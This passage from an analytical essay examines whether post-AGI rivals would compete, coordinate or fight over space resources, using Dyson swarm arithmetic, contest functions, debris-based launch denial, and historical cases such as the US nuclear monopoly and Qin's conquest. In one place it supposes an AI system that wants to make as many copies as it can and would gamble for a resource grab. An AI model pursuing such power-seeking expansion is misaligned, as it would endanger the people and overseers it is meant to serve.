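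The result is a minimum because a world government might allow competition to continue. Assadi concludes that people need very confident beliefs to dismiss an evolutionary future. That is true of someone who relies on a single condition, because they must be 99 per cent sure of it to bring the minimum down to 1 per cent. But someone who is 80 per cent confident at each of the three steps gets a minimum of 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 per cent. The result is also sensitive to views about war in space, because raising the chance of a strong defensive advantage from 50 to 90 per cent cuts the 21 per cent in the example to about 4 per cent.

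MacAskill expects borders to become more secure if technology one day stops improving. Assadi observes that rapid change has so far given no single way of organising society enough time to displace the rest. If technology stood still, selection could eventually leave only one. Both could be right if borders stayed fixed while groups inside them went on competing.

### Rivals with whom no bargain is possible

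Coordination works only if the rivals prefer a deal to a race. In his 2025 talk on whether good values can survive competition, Joe Carlsmith distinguished two problems that he thinks people too often confuse: competition that leaves everyone worse off than some available agreement would, and a rival that wants the destructive competition for its own sake.

Suppose Arden wants to fill a galaxy with happy people and Brule wants to fill it with statues. If they race, they burn 60 per cent of its resources and end up with 20 per cent each. If they agree to go slowly, they burn almost nothing and get about half each. Both gain from the agreement, even though they share no values. Now suppose Arden's rival is instead the Locusts, who have no use for the resources that the agreement would save. Arden then has nothing to offer them. Locusts who enjoy building weapons would also refuse any limit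 on arsenals.

The argument works only if the Locusts are extreme. Colonisers who wanted to end up with as much territory as possible might still agree to slow down in return for a larger share. Carlsmith admits that he can pick the most awkward rival from all possible values, and that real competition might never produce it. But he also sees some pressure in that direction, because groups that come to value growth and power for their own sake may do better than groups that want them for something else.

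Carlsmith is optimistic that rivals could avoid much of the waste by coordinating. The usual answer to Locusts is to stop anyone from creating them, or to keep them from growing powerful. He finds that answer frightening, because a government strong enough to enforce it could become a tyranny or end experiment and learning. He still thinks the best futures would need a good deal of such control.

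Carlsmith is less sure how bad a universe of pure expanders would be. They would have to build spaceships and solve new problems, so they would probably be highly intelligent. If consciousness comes with that kind of intelligence, they would be conscious too. They might cooperate, and they might live in many different ways instead of converging on one. But they would also fight wars, and even expanders who were kind to useful allies might not be kind to the weak. Carlsmith compares the question to how people feel about nature, which some admire and others find appalling. He thinks a world of unlimited competition could plausibly be so bad that nobody should simply let it happen.

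### Competition between governments

Competition might make people's lives worse even if nobody wanted to behave like a Locust. At a workshop in July 2025, the political scientist Morgan MacInnes presented work with Allan Dafoe on how competition affects the way states treat their citizens. *Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria Workshop at ICML 2025* (Schaeffer, 2025) summarizes the argument. A society's institutions affect both how well its people live and how well it competes, so competition favors some institutions over others. A technology that seems harmless can therefore make people worse off if it gives an advantage to institutions that limit their welfare.

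A technology could shift the military advantage from generous governments to harsh ones while making every state richer. Suppose a generous state produces 100 units a year and spends 50 on its citizens, leaving 50 for weapons. A harsh state spends only 10 on its citizens, but they are sick and badly educated, so it produces 50 and has 40 left for weapons. The generous state is stronger. Then both acquire automated factories and produce 200 units, however they treat their people. The generous state now has 150 units for weapons and the harsh one has 190.

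In earlier work, MacInnes and colleagues used bronze and iron as examples. Bronze was so scarce that only a small elite could fight with it, and this elite came to dominate everyone else. Iron was plentiful enough to arm many ordinary people, after which power spread more widely and economic inequality fell. So technology can also change institutions in ways that help most people.

Schaeffer, who attended the talk, could not tell whether it was full of platitudes or clearly wrong. The early steps of the argument are hard to dispute, but the conclusion holds only where competition is strong enough, and it is hard to say how strong that is.

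Liam Patell of the research organisation GovAI answered MacInnes in his own talk. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*, Patell used evolutionary game theory, which studies how successful strategies spread through a population. He argued that under certain conditions, such as when only two states compete, there are equilibria in which citizens keep their welfare.

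The two states may not reach a good equilibrium even if one exists, and new competitors may appear. Two governments might keep control of all their settlements within the solar system, where messages take hours. Control would be harder to keep over colonies around other stars, where messages take years, and every colony that stopped obeying its home government would become another competitor.

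## The view that one competitor would win outright

Hanson's frontier depends on several rivals setting out for the stars, but one power might win before that happens. Jordan Stone, who works on space governance, thinks that if nobody dominates Earth soon after superintelligent AI arrives, somebody will probably achieve dominance in space by building there on a huge scale.

Stone divides the contest into three stages. The first is over Earth, and the winner would be whoever controls the most powerful AI or first masters self-copying machines. If several powers survive that stage, they compete for the Sun's energy, and if nobody wins there either, they compete for the galaxy. Stone's rough guess is that the first stage will settle about 70 per cent of the long-term future and the second about 30 per cent, leaving almost nothing for the third.

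The third stage matters so little because whoever controlled the Sun's energy could probably stop anyone else from leaving. A power without a large supply of energy in space might use lasers to push a ship to Alpha Centauri, the nearest star system. A rival that stayed behind to collect sunlight could later block the lasers or launch faster ships. Stone doubts that any one power could take the whole galaxy if several left with comparable resources.

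### How a Dyson swarm grows

In Armstrong and Sandberg's design for a Dyson swarm, the solar collectors are large, thin mirrors that focus light on heat engines or solar cells. The material comes from Mercury, and the finished collectors beam power back to the planet so that machines can mine and launch more material. Starting from one square kilometre of solar panels, the machines would take Mercury apart in 31 years and 85 days.

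Their assumptions imply very fast growth. At Mercury's distance from the Sun, each square kilometre of collectors receives about 9 billion watts. A third of this becomes usable power, and a tenth of that lifts material off the planet at 9 million joules per kilogram, or about 34 kilograms a second. Half of the material is good enough for collectors, which weigh 3.92 kilograms per square metre. Each square kilometre therefore raises enough for about 137 more every year, but these take five years to make and put into position. If A(t) is the area at work after t years, then

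dA/dt = 137 × A(t − 5)

and the area ends up growing about 2.7 times a year.

Because the total roughly triples every year, machines mine nearly all of the material near the end. Stone says they mine 99 per cent of it in the last 4 of the 31 years, where Armstrong and Sandberg say only "most". Stone's figure is about right, since a total that triples every year is 1/81 of its final size four years before the end. The same arithmetic fits Stone's estimate that a rival starting four years late would need about 80 times the leader's first investment to catch up, or $40 billion if the leader had spent $500 million. Some governments could afford that, but Stone adds that they might be unable to build and launch so many collectors in time.

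Even a thousandth of a swarm would be an enormous asset, supplying about 7 billion times as much power as the world used in 2019. Stone's figure of 700 million times Earth's output is too low. A thousandth of the Sun's output is 3.8 × 10²³ watts, of which collectors with one-third efficiency would deliver 1.3 × 10²³. World power use in 2019 was 18.35 trillion watts, according to Project Dyson (2026), a website on swarm engineering. Using Ord's lower figure for humanity's supply raises the ratio to 11 billion. If the swarm tripled every year, it would reach this size about six years before it was complete.

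The timescale is much less certain. Stone expects a full swarm to take between 20 and 60 years, but when a reader asked why, Stone cited unpublished modelling. Smith (2021), in *Viability of a Dyson Swarm as a Form of Dyson Sphere*, allowed about fifty years for a far smaller swarm that would supply little more power than Earth used in 2019. By contrast, Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) describes a solar power system, designed by the physicist Damon Binder, that robots could double in weeks. Faster growth makes a small lead more valuable. If a swarm doubled every four weeks, a rival that started six months late would have a swarm about 90 times smaller.

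Heat could prevent the final burst of growth. According to *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, if all the Sun's power went to Mercury, the planet would have to reach about 97,000 kelvin to radiate it away. No known material stays solid much above 4,000 kelvin. If machines could work at 4,000 kelvin and half the power went into lifting material, dismantling the planet would take about 50 years. At 2,000 kelvin, roughly where Mercury's rocks melt, it would take about 850 years. The leader would reach the heat limit some two decades into the project, and a rival with its own source of material could then start to catch up.

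Stone would rather mine asteroids, which lose heat more easily because they are small and far apart. But the asteroid belt has less than a hundredth of Mercury's mass. Half of the belt's mass, spread over a sphere at Mercury's distance from the Sun, would make a layer of iron less than four thousandths of a millimetre thick. That might be enough, since Armstrong and Sandberg suggest a film of about a thousandth of a millimetre on a network of struts.

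### Building in front of a rival

Two powers might share the Sun by each building half a swarm of collectors. Stone doubts that this would last, because either could move closer to the Sun and shade the other's collectors. Moving closer would also take less material, because a sphere at half the distance has a quarter of the area. The other side would then have to move closer still, until its collectors could no longer get rid of their heat.

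That limit leaves a lot of room inside Mercury's orbit. A flat black plate at Mercury's distance, facing the Sun and radiating from both sides, settles at about 530 kelvin. At a tenth of that distance it reaches about 1,690 kelvin, which is below the melting point of iron.

The powers could not take half the sky each, because every orbit goes all the way around the Sun. Two circular orbits of the same size but different tilts cross at two points. Centauri Dreams' *Megastructures* (2025) mentions that only a limited number of belts of collectors can fit in a swarm without crossing. Armstrong and Sandberg consider collisions and shading manageable, but they are describing a single coordinated project. Rivals would need a treaty on who could orbit where, and some way to enforce it.

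Shading also weakens Stone's case for the first mover. A rival four years behind would have about an eightieth of the leader's collectors. At a tenth of the leader's distance from the Sun, a hundredth as many collectors would be enough to block all the leader's light, so the rival could already do this if its collectors could work that close in. Stone accepts that the winner might then be whoever built the most heat-resistant collectors. The leader's best protection would be to attack before the rival had finished building.

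### Outgrowing the rest of the world

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson considers whether a country could win without fighting, simply by growing faster. When countries grow at the same steady percentage rate, the ratio between their economies never changes. But if AI and robots could do all work, a country could use its output to make more workers, who would produce more output. Growth would then speed up as the economy got larger. Davidson models this as

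Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is a country's starting output and k sets the pace. Take two countries that begin with 60 and 40 per cent of world output and do not trade. By the time the larger has grown sevenfold, the smaller has grown only 2.3-fold, and the larger has 82 per cent of the total. Once the larger has grown 61-fold, it has 97 per cent.

A country would need more than half of world output to do this, because other countries could otherwise trade among themselves and grow faster as a bloc. The United States has about a quarter. Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and Davidson estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70 per cent. Multiplying the ratio of American output to the rest of the world's, about one to three, by eight gives a share of about 73 per cent. The share itself could not rise eightfold, since that would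 exceed total world output.

Davidson's main reason for doubting that one country would win outright is that others would copy its technology. American AI companies would want to sell their services to German factories, for example, which would then make the new robots themselves. To prevent this, the American government would have to block sales that made its own companies richer. Davidson thinks the leading country could probably outgrow the rest, but only if it made a concerted effort to stop others from copying it. One reader of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* replied on the forum LessWrong that leaks would become rare once AI systems did all the sensitive research, because no human would know the secrets. The reader also thought that even a small nation with a long enough head start could outgrow everyone else, provided nobody attacked it or cut off its trade.

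Davidson also considers whether a country could get ahead by claiming the resources of space. A country with 60 per cent of world output might get only 60 per cent of the Sun's energy, which would leave it no more dominant than before. But claiming resources could make a temporary lead permanent. A country that had 90 per cent of world output because of its technology would lose that lead once others caught up, unless it had already claimed 90 per cent of the Sun's energy.

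Even a company might win outright, though Davidson thinks this is unlikely. It would first need a monopoly on the best AI. If it then acquired $1 trillion of machinery that could double every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months, compared with about $400 trillion in the rest of the world.

### Closing the way to space

A leader might also keep its lead by stopping anyone from following. Fin Moorhouse examines one method in Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (2025). The leader would send self-sufficient machines into space and then fill the orbits around Earth with sand or metal pellets. A rocket passing through them would suffer an average number of fatal collisions equal to

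E = nσvT

where n is the number of pieces per cubic metre, σ the rocket's cross-section, v the relative speed and T the time it spends among them. Its chance of getting through is e⁻ᴱ. At present E is about five in ten million. If it rose to 10, a rival would need about 15,000 launches for an even chance that one got through.

On Moorhouse's worst-case assumptions, each kilogram of debris adds 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ to E, so E would reach 10 with about 59,000 tonnes of debris. Moorhouse gives 6,000 tonnes, apparently because of an error converting kilograms to tonnes. The world launched only about 2,000 tonnes of payload in 2024.

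Even with the lower figure, Moorhouse doubts the plan would work. Other countries would notice and could bomb the launch sites or rush their own machines into space. Thin shields, like those on the International Space Station, can break up small fragments before they do serious damage. A power strong enough to hold off the rest of the world while it launched all this debris could probably have taken over Earth directly. A base on the Moon would be harder to attack, but sand launched from there would take months to settle into a low orbit, and most of it would probably miss. In the shorter *Could space debris block access to outer space*, Moorhouse leaves open whether someone could find a better way to block launches.

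### Would anyone get a head start?

A reader of Stone's argument objected that rivals would start growing at nearly the same time. Anyone who could build self-copying factories in space could also build them on Earth, and every power with that technology would already be expanding as fast as possible. None would wait a year, because it would lose too much by waiting. If each side's swarm triples every year and both draw on the same material until it runs out, a rival that starts a year late ends up with a quarter of the material. One that starts a month late gets about 48 per cent, which is nearly an even split.

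Binder's work supports the objection. In Forethought's *How fast is post AGI growth*, he estimates that an economy of self-copying machines would double roughly every year, and argues that competition makes it hard for anyone to hold back. Stone answered that a weaker power could turn to space while stronger ones were still building up their economies on Earth. For instance, it might already own mines and factories in space, or spend far more on them than its rivals thought sensible.

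A competitor might also try to keep its project secret. Collectors a few millimetres thick would be hard to see edge-on, and their owner could say they were powering an asteroid mine. Stone gives this only about a 20 per cent chance of working, and then only briefly. Another reader found even that implausible, because developing a self-copying factory in deep space would take a larger research effort than the Apollo programme and would be very hard to hide.

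Davidson replied to Stone that Earth may have enough room for growth that the contest would be decided before anyone needed to go to space. Earth receives more than ten thousand times as much power from sunlight as humanity uses, and the larger country in the 60–40 example needed to grow only 61-fold to reach 97 per cent. Stone accepted that the second stage might not matter very much. If Davidson is right, one competitor would still win outright, but before the race for space began.

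### A four-year monopoly on the bomb

The United States had the world's only atomic bombs for four years, from its first test in July 1945 until the Soviet Union's in August 1949. It also had the largest economy, with more than a quarter of world output. Its nuclear monopoly was as long as the lead in Stone's example, yet the United States did not turn it into lasting dominance.

One reason is that the United States had few bombs, about 13 in 1947 and 50 in 1948. It could have destroyed cities with them, but not occupied the Soviet Union, whose army already held much of eastern Europe. The American public wanted its soldiers home, and the armed forces shrank from about 12 million people to about 1.5 million in two years. In 1946 the American government offered to give up its bombs once an international authority controlled all atomic energy. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first,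 and the talks failed. When the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in 1948, the United States sent food and coal by air instead of attacking.

The technology spread much as Davidson would expect. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the American project, passed details of the design to Soviet agents, and the first Soviet bomb closely copied the one dropped on Nagasaki. In the summer of 1949, the Central Intelligence Agency still thought mid-1953 was the most likely date for a Soviet test. Both countries then kept arming for decades.

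This is good evidence that a leader may not use its advantage and may not know how soon that advantage will end. It is weaker evidence on whether a swarm's owner could win, because bombs, unlike a swarm, cannot build more of themselves. A lead that tripled every year would give its owner far more power by the fourth year than the United States had in 1949.

### How one state conquered China

China's Warring States period ended with one winner. Seven large states fought for territory from the fifth century BC until 221 BC, when Qin conquered the last of its rivals.

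The state of Wei was at first stronger than Qin and had reformed its government earlier. From 356 BC Qin's minister Shang Yang adapted such reforms and took them further, registering households for tax and military service and rewarding soldiers with rank and land. Copying therefore helped Qin, a latecomer, overtake Wei and then conquer all its rivals.

Qin also gained resources outside the main contest by conquering Shu, in what is now Sichuan, in 316 BC. Its engineers later irrigated the plain there, which helped to feed its armies. The other states formed several alliances against Qin, but the members distrusted each other, and Qin encouraged them to make separate deals. Between 230 and 221 BC, Qin conquered the six remaining states one after another. Qi, which had done little to help the others, fell last.

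Qin could conquer and keep its neighbours' land, and each conquest gave it more farmers to tax and more soldiers for the next. Its rulers wanted to conquer the other states, and they had 135 years between Shang Yang's first reforms and the final victory. The United States had a nuclear monopoly for four years, an ocean between it and its rival, and no plan to rule the world. A swarm would resemble Qin's farmland more than the American bombs, because it would add to its owner's power as it grew. But Qin still had to send armies to turn its greater strength into control.

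The Qin dynasty kept its empire for only 15 years. The First Emperor died in 210 BC, revolts broke out the next year, and the dynasty fell in 206 BC. Davidson expects that a government that had outgrown the rest of the world could stop part of its own economy from breaking away. Qin, however, had no foreign rival of comparable strength left and still lost to rebels inside its borders. The Han dynasty reunited China in 202 BC and kept many of Qin's institutions. It ruled, with one interruption, until AD 220, when the empire split into three.

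## Whether abundance makes rivals fight less or race harder

Unlike Qin's rulers, who could get more farmland only by taking it from their neighbours, rivals in space could grow enormously richer without taking anything from each other, because nearly everything within reach belongs to nobody. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, argued in a 2018 talk that this prospect should make fighting over resources look pointless. The computer engineer Wei Dai has argued that rivals would use up much of what they own to win a larger share of what nobody owns yet.

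### A thousand times as much

Suppose two rivals, Arden and Brule, each own 0.5 of a total of 1 unit of resources. While the total is fixed, one side can gain only what the other loses. If the total grows to 1.5 and Arden takes 90 per cent of the new total, Brule falls from 0.5 to 0.15. But if the total grows to 1,000 and Arden takes the same share, Brule ends up with 100, which is 200 times what it had.

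Drexler's essay *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, named for futures that nearly everyone would prefer to the present, measures the value of wealth by its logarithm, so every doubling counts equally. If Arden and its rival split the new total of 1,000 equally, Arden's wealth rises from 0.5 to 500, almost ten doublings. Taking 90 per cent instead would add less than one more doubling. Because trying to take that much could start a war, Drexler concludes that Arden does better to aim for a division that its rival finds reasonably fair.

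How much risk it takes to deter Arden depends on what a failed grab would destroy. Suppose failure wipes out the whole expansion and leaves Arden with its original 0.5. Sharing multiplies Arden's wealth by 1,000 for certain, while a successful grab multiplies it by 1,800. The grab is worthwhile only if its chance of success, p, satisfies

p > ln 1,000 / ln 1,800 ≈ 0.92

If the total grew by only half, the threshold would be ln 1.5 / ln 2.7, or 41 per cent. If it grew by a factor of twenty trillion or more, as it would if the two sides went from using humanity's present power supply to using the Sun's whole output, the threshold would be 98 per cent.

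Suppose instead that failure destroys nothing and leaves Arden with 10 per cent of the total. The threshold is then ln 5 / ln 9, or 73 per cent. The size of the total cancels out, so Arden is as willing to gamble for 900 out of 1,000 as for 0.9 out of 1. Abundance therefore restrains rivals when a fight would endanger the new wealth, as a war between two fleets of solar collectors might. It does much less to restrain a race to claim asteroids, because the loser gets fewer asteroids but none are destroyed.

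### What the argument needs

Drexler thinks defensive systems could protect even a much poorer party, so one side's wealth need not threaten the other's security. If they couldn't, Brule would have little reason to be content with its 100, because Arden could use its 900 to buy nine times as many weapons as Brule could.

People also care about being richer than others. Drexler suggests that abundance could make everyone richer without changing who is richer than whom, with billionaires building starships while the world's poorest people have only orbital spacecraft. But no amount of growth can satisfy two parties who each want power over the other, and the essay accepts that this remains a problem.

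The argument also depends on rivals making one large decision from where they stand today. According to the essay, most people would care far more about doubling an income of $100,000 than about doubling one of $100 million, and a series of small decisions differs from a single decision about a vast expansion. Suppose the thousandfold growth arrives as ten doublings, and Arden loses only its gain from the current doubling if a grab fails. The threshold at each step is then ln 2 / ln 3.6, or 54 per cent, compared with 92 per cent for the single decision. Rivals who claimed the solar system a few asteroids at a time would face choices more like these smaller ones.

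### Actors who never have enough

Logarithmic utility suits people whose needs are mostly met, but not actors who value resources in direct proportion to the amount. Shulman's Eudaimonians are such actors if they value every additional happy life as much as the last one, and so is an AI system that wants to make as many copies of something as it can. For them, a grab that risks the whole expansion is worthwhile if its chance of success is above 56 per cent, and further growth in total resources hardly changes that figure.

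Dai has raised a more extreme possibility. A black hole could absorb the waste entropy from computing, and its capacity grows with the square of its mass, so half the mass would provide only a quarter of the capacity. An actor who valued resources this way would risk losing a guaranteed half to try for 90 per cent, even with slightly less than a one-in-three chance of success.

| Value of resources | Chance needed if failure destroys the expansion | Chance needed if failure leaves 10% of the total |
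| --- | --- | --- |
| Logarithm of the amount | 92% | 73% |
| In proportion to the amount | 56% | 50% |
| Square of the amount | 31% | 30% |

Actors of the last kind would also gain the most from cooperating. If Arden and Brule shared one large black hole, each would have twice the capacity it would get from its own black hole of half the mass.

### When the cautious side gives way

Abundance can also make a grab safer by making its victim less willing to fight. Suppose Arden announces that it is taking 90 per cent, and Brule can resist only by starting a war that destroys the expansion. Brule gets 0.5 if it fights. With a thousandfold expansion it would get 100 by giving in, so it gives in. If growth were only a half, giving in would get it just 0.15, so it would fight.

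Dai invented a small game with a similar result. Arden values its own victory at 3 and Brule's at 2, since it thinks Brule's plans are fairly good. Brule values its own victory at 3 and Arden's at 0, and both value mutual ruin at 0. Arden moves first and can surrender, wait, or take a gamble that gives it a 60 per cent chance of winning and otherwise ruins both sides. If Arden waits, Brule gets the same choices, and its gamble has the same odds. If both wait, each has an even chance of winning.

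Brule would gamble, because gambling is worth 1.8 (0.6 × 3) and an even chance of 3 is worth only 1.5. For Arden, waiting is therefore worth 1.2 (0.6 × 2), gambling is worth 1.8, and surrendering is worth 2. So Arden surrenders at once, and Brule wins everything without anyone taking a risk. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, expects that most rivals for the stars could negotiate fairly easily. Dai replies that even an easy negotiation favours whichever side is more willing to risk ruin.

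### Burning one galaxy to win another

Economists study races like this with a contest function, a formula that turns each rival's effort into its share of the prize or its chance of winning. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2007), in *Economics of Conflict*, describe the most common version. A side that spends x against a rival's y gets

xᵐ / (xᵐ + yᵐ)

The exponent m measures how decisive the contest is. The higher m is, the more a side gains from a small lead in spending. Skaperdas and Vaidya (2025) note in *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets* that economists typically assume m is no greater than 1, which ensures that each side has a settled best level of spending.

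In Dai's example, m is 1. Two players each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second by burning part of what they own. If Arden burns a and Brule burns b, Arden ends up with

0.5 − a + a/(a + b)

Burning a little more increases Arden's share of the second galaxy at the rate b/(a + b)². Arden should keep burning until this rate falls to 1, because past that point it would burn more than it wins. Brule faces the same problem, so both burn the same amount and the condition becomes 1/(4a) = 1. Each burns 0.25, half of what it owns, and they still divide the second galaxy equally. Each finishes with 0.75 of a galaxy, but would have had a whole one if they had agreed not to race.

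For a prize of size V and any m up to 2, by the same steps, each side burns mV/4, or everything it owns if that is less. A larger prize therefore makes both sides race harder. If m is 1 and there are two unclaimed galaxies instead of one, each side burns everything it owns.

| | m = 1 | m = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each side burns | 0.25 | 0.025 |
| Each side ends up with | 0.75 | 0.975 |
| Share won by spending twice as much as the rival | 67% | 52% |
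| Share won by spending ten times as much | 91% | 56% |

The total used up also rises with the number of contestants. N contestants together use up mV(N − 1)/N, so at m = 1 two rivals use up half the value of the prize and ten use up 90 per cent. People behave roughly as the formula predicts, at least when m is 1. In laboratory contests that Millner and Pratt ran in 1989, pairs of players together spent 56 per cent of the prize's value, against a prediction of 50 per cent. When m was 3, they spent 84 per cent.

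Racing harder need not mean wasting a larger share of the total. If the prize is a thousand galaxies, Arden and Brule can burn only the one they already own, about 0.1 per cent of the total. The waste becomes serious if they can use each prize to fuel the race for the next. If each prize is twice as large as the last and both sides plan only one prize ahead, they will burn everything they have won in every round and finish with about half of all they ever claimed.

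### What extra spending buys

Greenblatt doubts that extra spending would win much. He guesses that a tiny fraction of a civilisation's resources could launch an enormous number of probes at close to top speed, though he says he has not looked into this seriously. In the contest function, this means a very low m. At m = 0.1, a side that outspends its rival ten to one gets only 56 per cent.

Sandberg supports this as far as speed is concerned. Suppose a civilisation wants to reach everything in a huge sphere by the same date, so it sends slow probes to near targets and faster ones to distant targets. If the fastest approach the speed of light, it should make about 27 per cent of its starting mass into probes and burn the other 73 per cent to launch them. The mass it burns is very little compared with the mass it can reach. By Sandberg's method, one solar system could send about 54,000 tonnes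 of probes towards each of the 10²² stars in the reachable universe, at 96 per cent of the speed of light. Sandberg gives a tenth of this tonnage, apparently because of an arithmetical slip. The calculation assumes that engineers can turn mass into energy perfectly.

Gathering more fuel barely changes this conclusion. The volume of space a civilisation harvests grows with the cube of the region's radius, so giving each probe a hundred million times more energy would require a region only 464 times as wide.

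Sandberg makes two exceptions. A civilisation might need huge numbers of spare probes so that some survive a dangerous route. And once both sides' probes fly at the top speed, each probe has an equal chance of arriving first. If Arden has two-thirds of the probes, it has a two-thirds chance of winning, which is the contest function with m = 1. So Dai's example could be right about the number of probes even if Greenblatt is right about their speed.

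Differences in distance would limit this lottery. If Arden starts ten light years closer to a star than Brule and both sides fly at top speed, Brule can win only if all of Arden's probes fail. Suppose one probe in a hundred survives the trip. Arden then needs about 460 probes for a 99 per cent chance that at least one arrives, and another 460 raise the chance to 99.99 per cent. Neither side has much reason to send more. But two powers launching from the solar system would be almost equally far from every star, so they could end up competing to send more probes to all of them.

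Toby Ord once thought that an uncoordinated race would probably squander most of the galaxy's resources, as Hanson's frontier model seems to suggest. He now puts the chance at about 30 per cent. Racers might use all the starlight available to them during the race and still consume very little of the galaxy's resources. In the 100,000 years that light takes to cross the Milky Way, the Sun gives off less than a hundred-millionth of the energy contained in its mass.

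Dai replies that colonists might learn to convert a star's mass directly into energy, perhaps with small black holes, and could then use up whole stars to reach the next ones. They might also put a lot of resources into warships. Sandberg leaves this out by assuming that nobody can take a claimed star. Ord agrees that a battle for each new star system could be very wasteful, and thinks nobody yet has a strong argument either way.

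Rivals might also waste resources by using them too early. In earlier work, Sandberg and two colleagues estimated that a civilisation could do 10³⁰ times as much computing with the same energy if it waited for the universe to cool. A rival that feared attack might not wait. But Charles Bennett, Robin Hanson and Jess Riedel argued in 2019 that waiting brings no such gain, because a civilisation can already get rid of its waste entropy just as efficiently.

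### The cost of staying armed

Drexler compares a fair division with a risky fight, but maintaining a division may require continued spending on arms. *Trade Interdependence, Arming and the Choice between War and Peace* (Garfinkel and Syropoulos, 2025) models two countries that must renegotiate their shares of a resource each period, and each arms to improve its bargaining position. A war would destroy part of the resource, but the winner would not need to arm afterwards.

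A simple example shows how this can lead to war. Arden and Brule divide 100 units a year equally, and each spends 25 on arms, so each keeps 25. A war would permanently destroy 40 per cent of the resource and give the winner the remaining 60 units a year. Each side has an even chance of winning, so it would get 30 a year on average, with no more spending on arms. Both have already armed this year, so fighting now would leave each side 20 units worse off on average in the first year and 5 better off in every later year. Each side therefore prefers war if it values next year's output at more than 80 per cent of this year's. Patience makes war more attractive here, although it helps Shulman's colonists during the race.

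Multiplying every figure in this example by a thousand would change nothing, so abundance alone would not prevent the war. But if war destroyed more than half the resource, neither side would want to fight, however patient it was. Sides that valued resources logarithmically would also be far more reluctant to risk losing everything.

Equality between rivals can make peace less stable. Garfinkel and Syropoulos find that evenly matched countries arm more heavily, so each would save more on arms by eliminating the other. When war is only moderately destructive and the countries gain little from trade, an armed peace can be stable between unequal countries but not between equal ones. An even division of the solar system might therefore seem fair to both sides but be harder to keep than an uneven one.

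More decisive weapons can make wars rarer. *Strategic Militarization, Deterrence and Wars* (Jackson and Morelli, 2007) models countries that first choose how much to arm and then whether to attack. When war would cause moderate losses, some countries arm lightly and risk attack, some arm heavily enough to attack the weak, and some arm just enough to deter the strong. If extra arms become more likely to decide a war, more countries deter each other and fewer wars occur, but spending on arms can rise.

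### Wars over resources on Earth

Whether a larger stock of resources encourages arming depends on whether the stock's total value rises or falls. *A Dynamic Theory of Resource Wars* (Acemoglu, Golosov and colleagues, 2012) shows that this depends on the elasticity of demand, which is the percentage by which buyers increase their purchases when the price falls by 1 per cent. If the elasticity is below 1, doubling the supply more than halves the price, so the whole stock is worth less, and so is less worth fighting over. If it is above 1, the larger stock is worth more.

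In one version of their model, several countries buy a resource from a single owner and arm to get better terms. If S is the stock that remains and σ is the elasticity, each country arms in proportion to

S^(1 − 1/σ)

A thousandfold increase in the stock then has very different effects.

| Elasticity of demand | Arming after a thousandfold increase |
| --- | --- |
| 0.5 | Falls to a thousandth |
| 1 | Does not change |
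| 2 | Rises about 32 times |
| Extremely high | Rises almost 1,000 times |

Drexler's logarithmic utility corresponds to an elasticity of 1. His rivals would spend as much on arms as before, but a much smaller share of their wealth. Dai's players value resources in proportion to the amount, which corresponds to an extremely high elasticity. Each of two such players would spend a quarter of the stock under the formula, as in Dai's example.

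For oil, the estimates of demand elasticity that Acemoglu and colleagues cite are below 1 even in the long run, so scarcity is the greater danger. Scarcity can also worsen when oil companies expect an invasion, because they will sell their stock before they lose it. This makes an invasion more attractive, so the war comes sooner. A government that controlled production could slow it to prevent this. But it could not promise good terms forever, so its customers would stay armed, and the cost of compensating them for their arms could lead to war.

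In ancient Lebanon, Egyptian and Mesopotamian rulers fought over cedar as the tall trees were running out, but other resource wars began with new wealth. Chile and Bolivia had long disagreed about their border in the Atacama Desert without fighting over it. Then the desert's nitrates became valuable for fertiliser and explosives. The two countries agreed in 1866 to share the proceeds from the desert's guano, but in 1879 Chile went to war with Bolivia and Peru. After Chile won, nitrates supplied nearly half of its government's revenue. Between 1932 and 1935, Bolivia and Paraguay fought over the Gran Chaco, which people wrongly believed was rich in oil. Rivals in space could make the same mistake about distant asteroids if they know little about them.

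Acemoglu and colleagues chose their main cases to illustrate a theory, so the cases are weak evidence of how often resources cause wars. In a broader statistical study published in 2015, Francesco Caselli, Massimo Morelli and Dominic Rohner found that the presence of oil and its distance from borders have helped to predict conflict between states since the Second World War. Conflict was more likely when the oil was close to a border, where a neighbour could seize it more easily.

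Studies of civil wars suggest that the kind of wealth matters too. Edward Miguel, Shanker Satyanath and Ernest Sergenti used rainfall to estimate the effect of growth on conflict in 41 African countries. They found that a fall of five percentage points in growth raised the risk of civil conflict by half in the following year, though Antonio Ciccone later disputed the result. In Colombia, Oeindrila Dube and Juan Vargas found that violence rose in coffee-growing areas when the price of coffee fell, but rose in oil-producing areas when the price of oil went up. Growing coffee takes a lot of labour, so a higher price raises wages and gives people a better alternative to fighting. Producing oil takes little labour, so a higher price mainly increases what an armed group can steal. Solar collectors that robots build and run would be more like oil than coffee, unless their owners could make them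 very hard to capture.

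## Whether holders of distant territory could keep it

Shulman, Hanson and MacAskill all expect the owners of star systems to keep them, and much of what they predict depends on this. The evidence is indirect. Economists and political scientists have studied how rivals hold property when no government protects it, and a few people have calculated what weapons could do across many light years.

### When anarchy lasts

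The economist Hirshleifer (1995), in *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, used "anarchy" to mean any system in which participants seize and defend resources without regulation from above. Hirshleifer's examples include miners and claim jumpers in the California gold rush, male elephant seals, and states struggling over the world's resources. Each contestant divides what it has between producing and fighting. If two of them put F₁ and F₂ into fighting, they get shares p₁ and p₂ of the resources, where

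p₁ / p₂ = (F₁ / F₂)^m

This is the contest function written as a ratio, so m still measures decisiveness. But here each side can use what it wins in later fighting, so an advantage can grow. Hirshleifer concluded that anarchy lasts only if m is below 1 and every contestant's income stays above the minimum it needs to survive. Otherwise it gives way to formless disorder or to a hierarchy.

Suppose Arden and Brule each spend a fifth of their resources on fighting, and an accident leaves Arden with 60 of their 100 star systems. If m is 0.5, Arden has 55 systems after one round of fighting and about 52 after two, and the two sides drift back to 50 each. If m is 1.5, Arden has 65 systems after one round, 71 after two and 99 after six.

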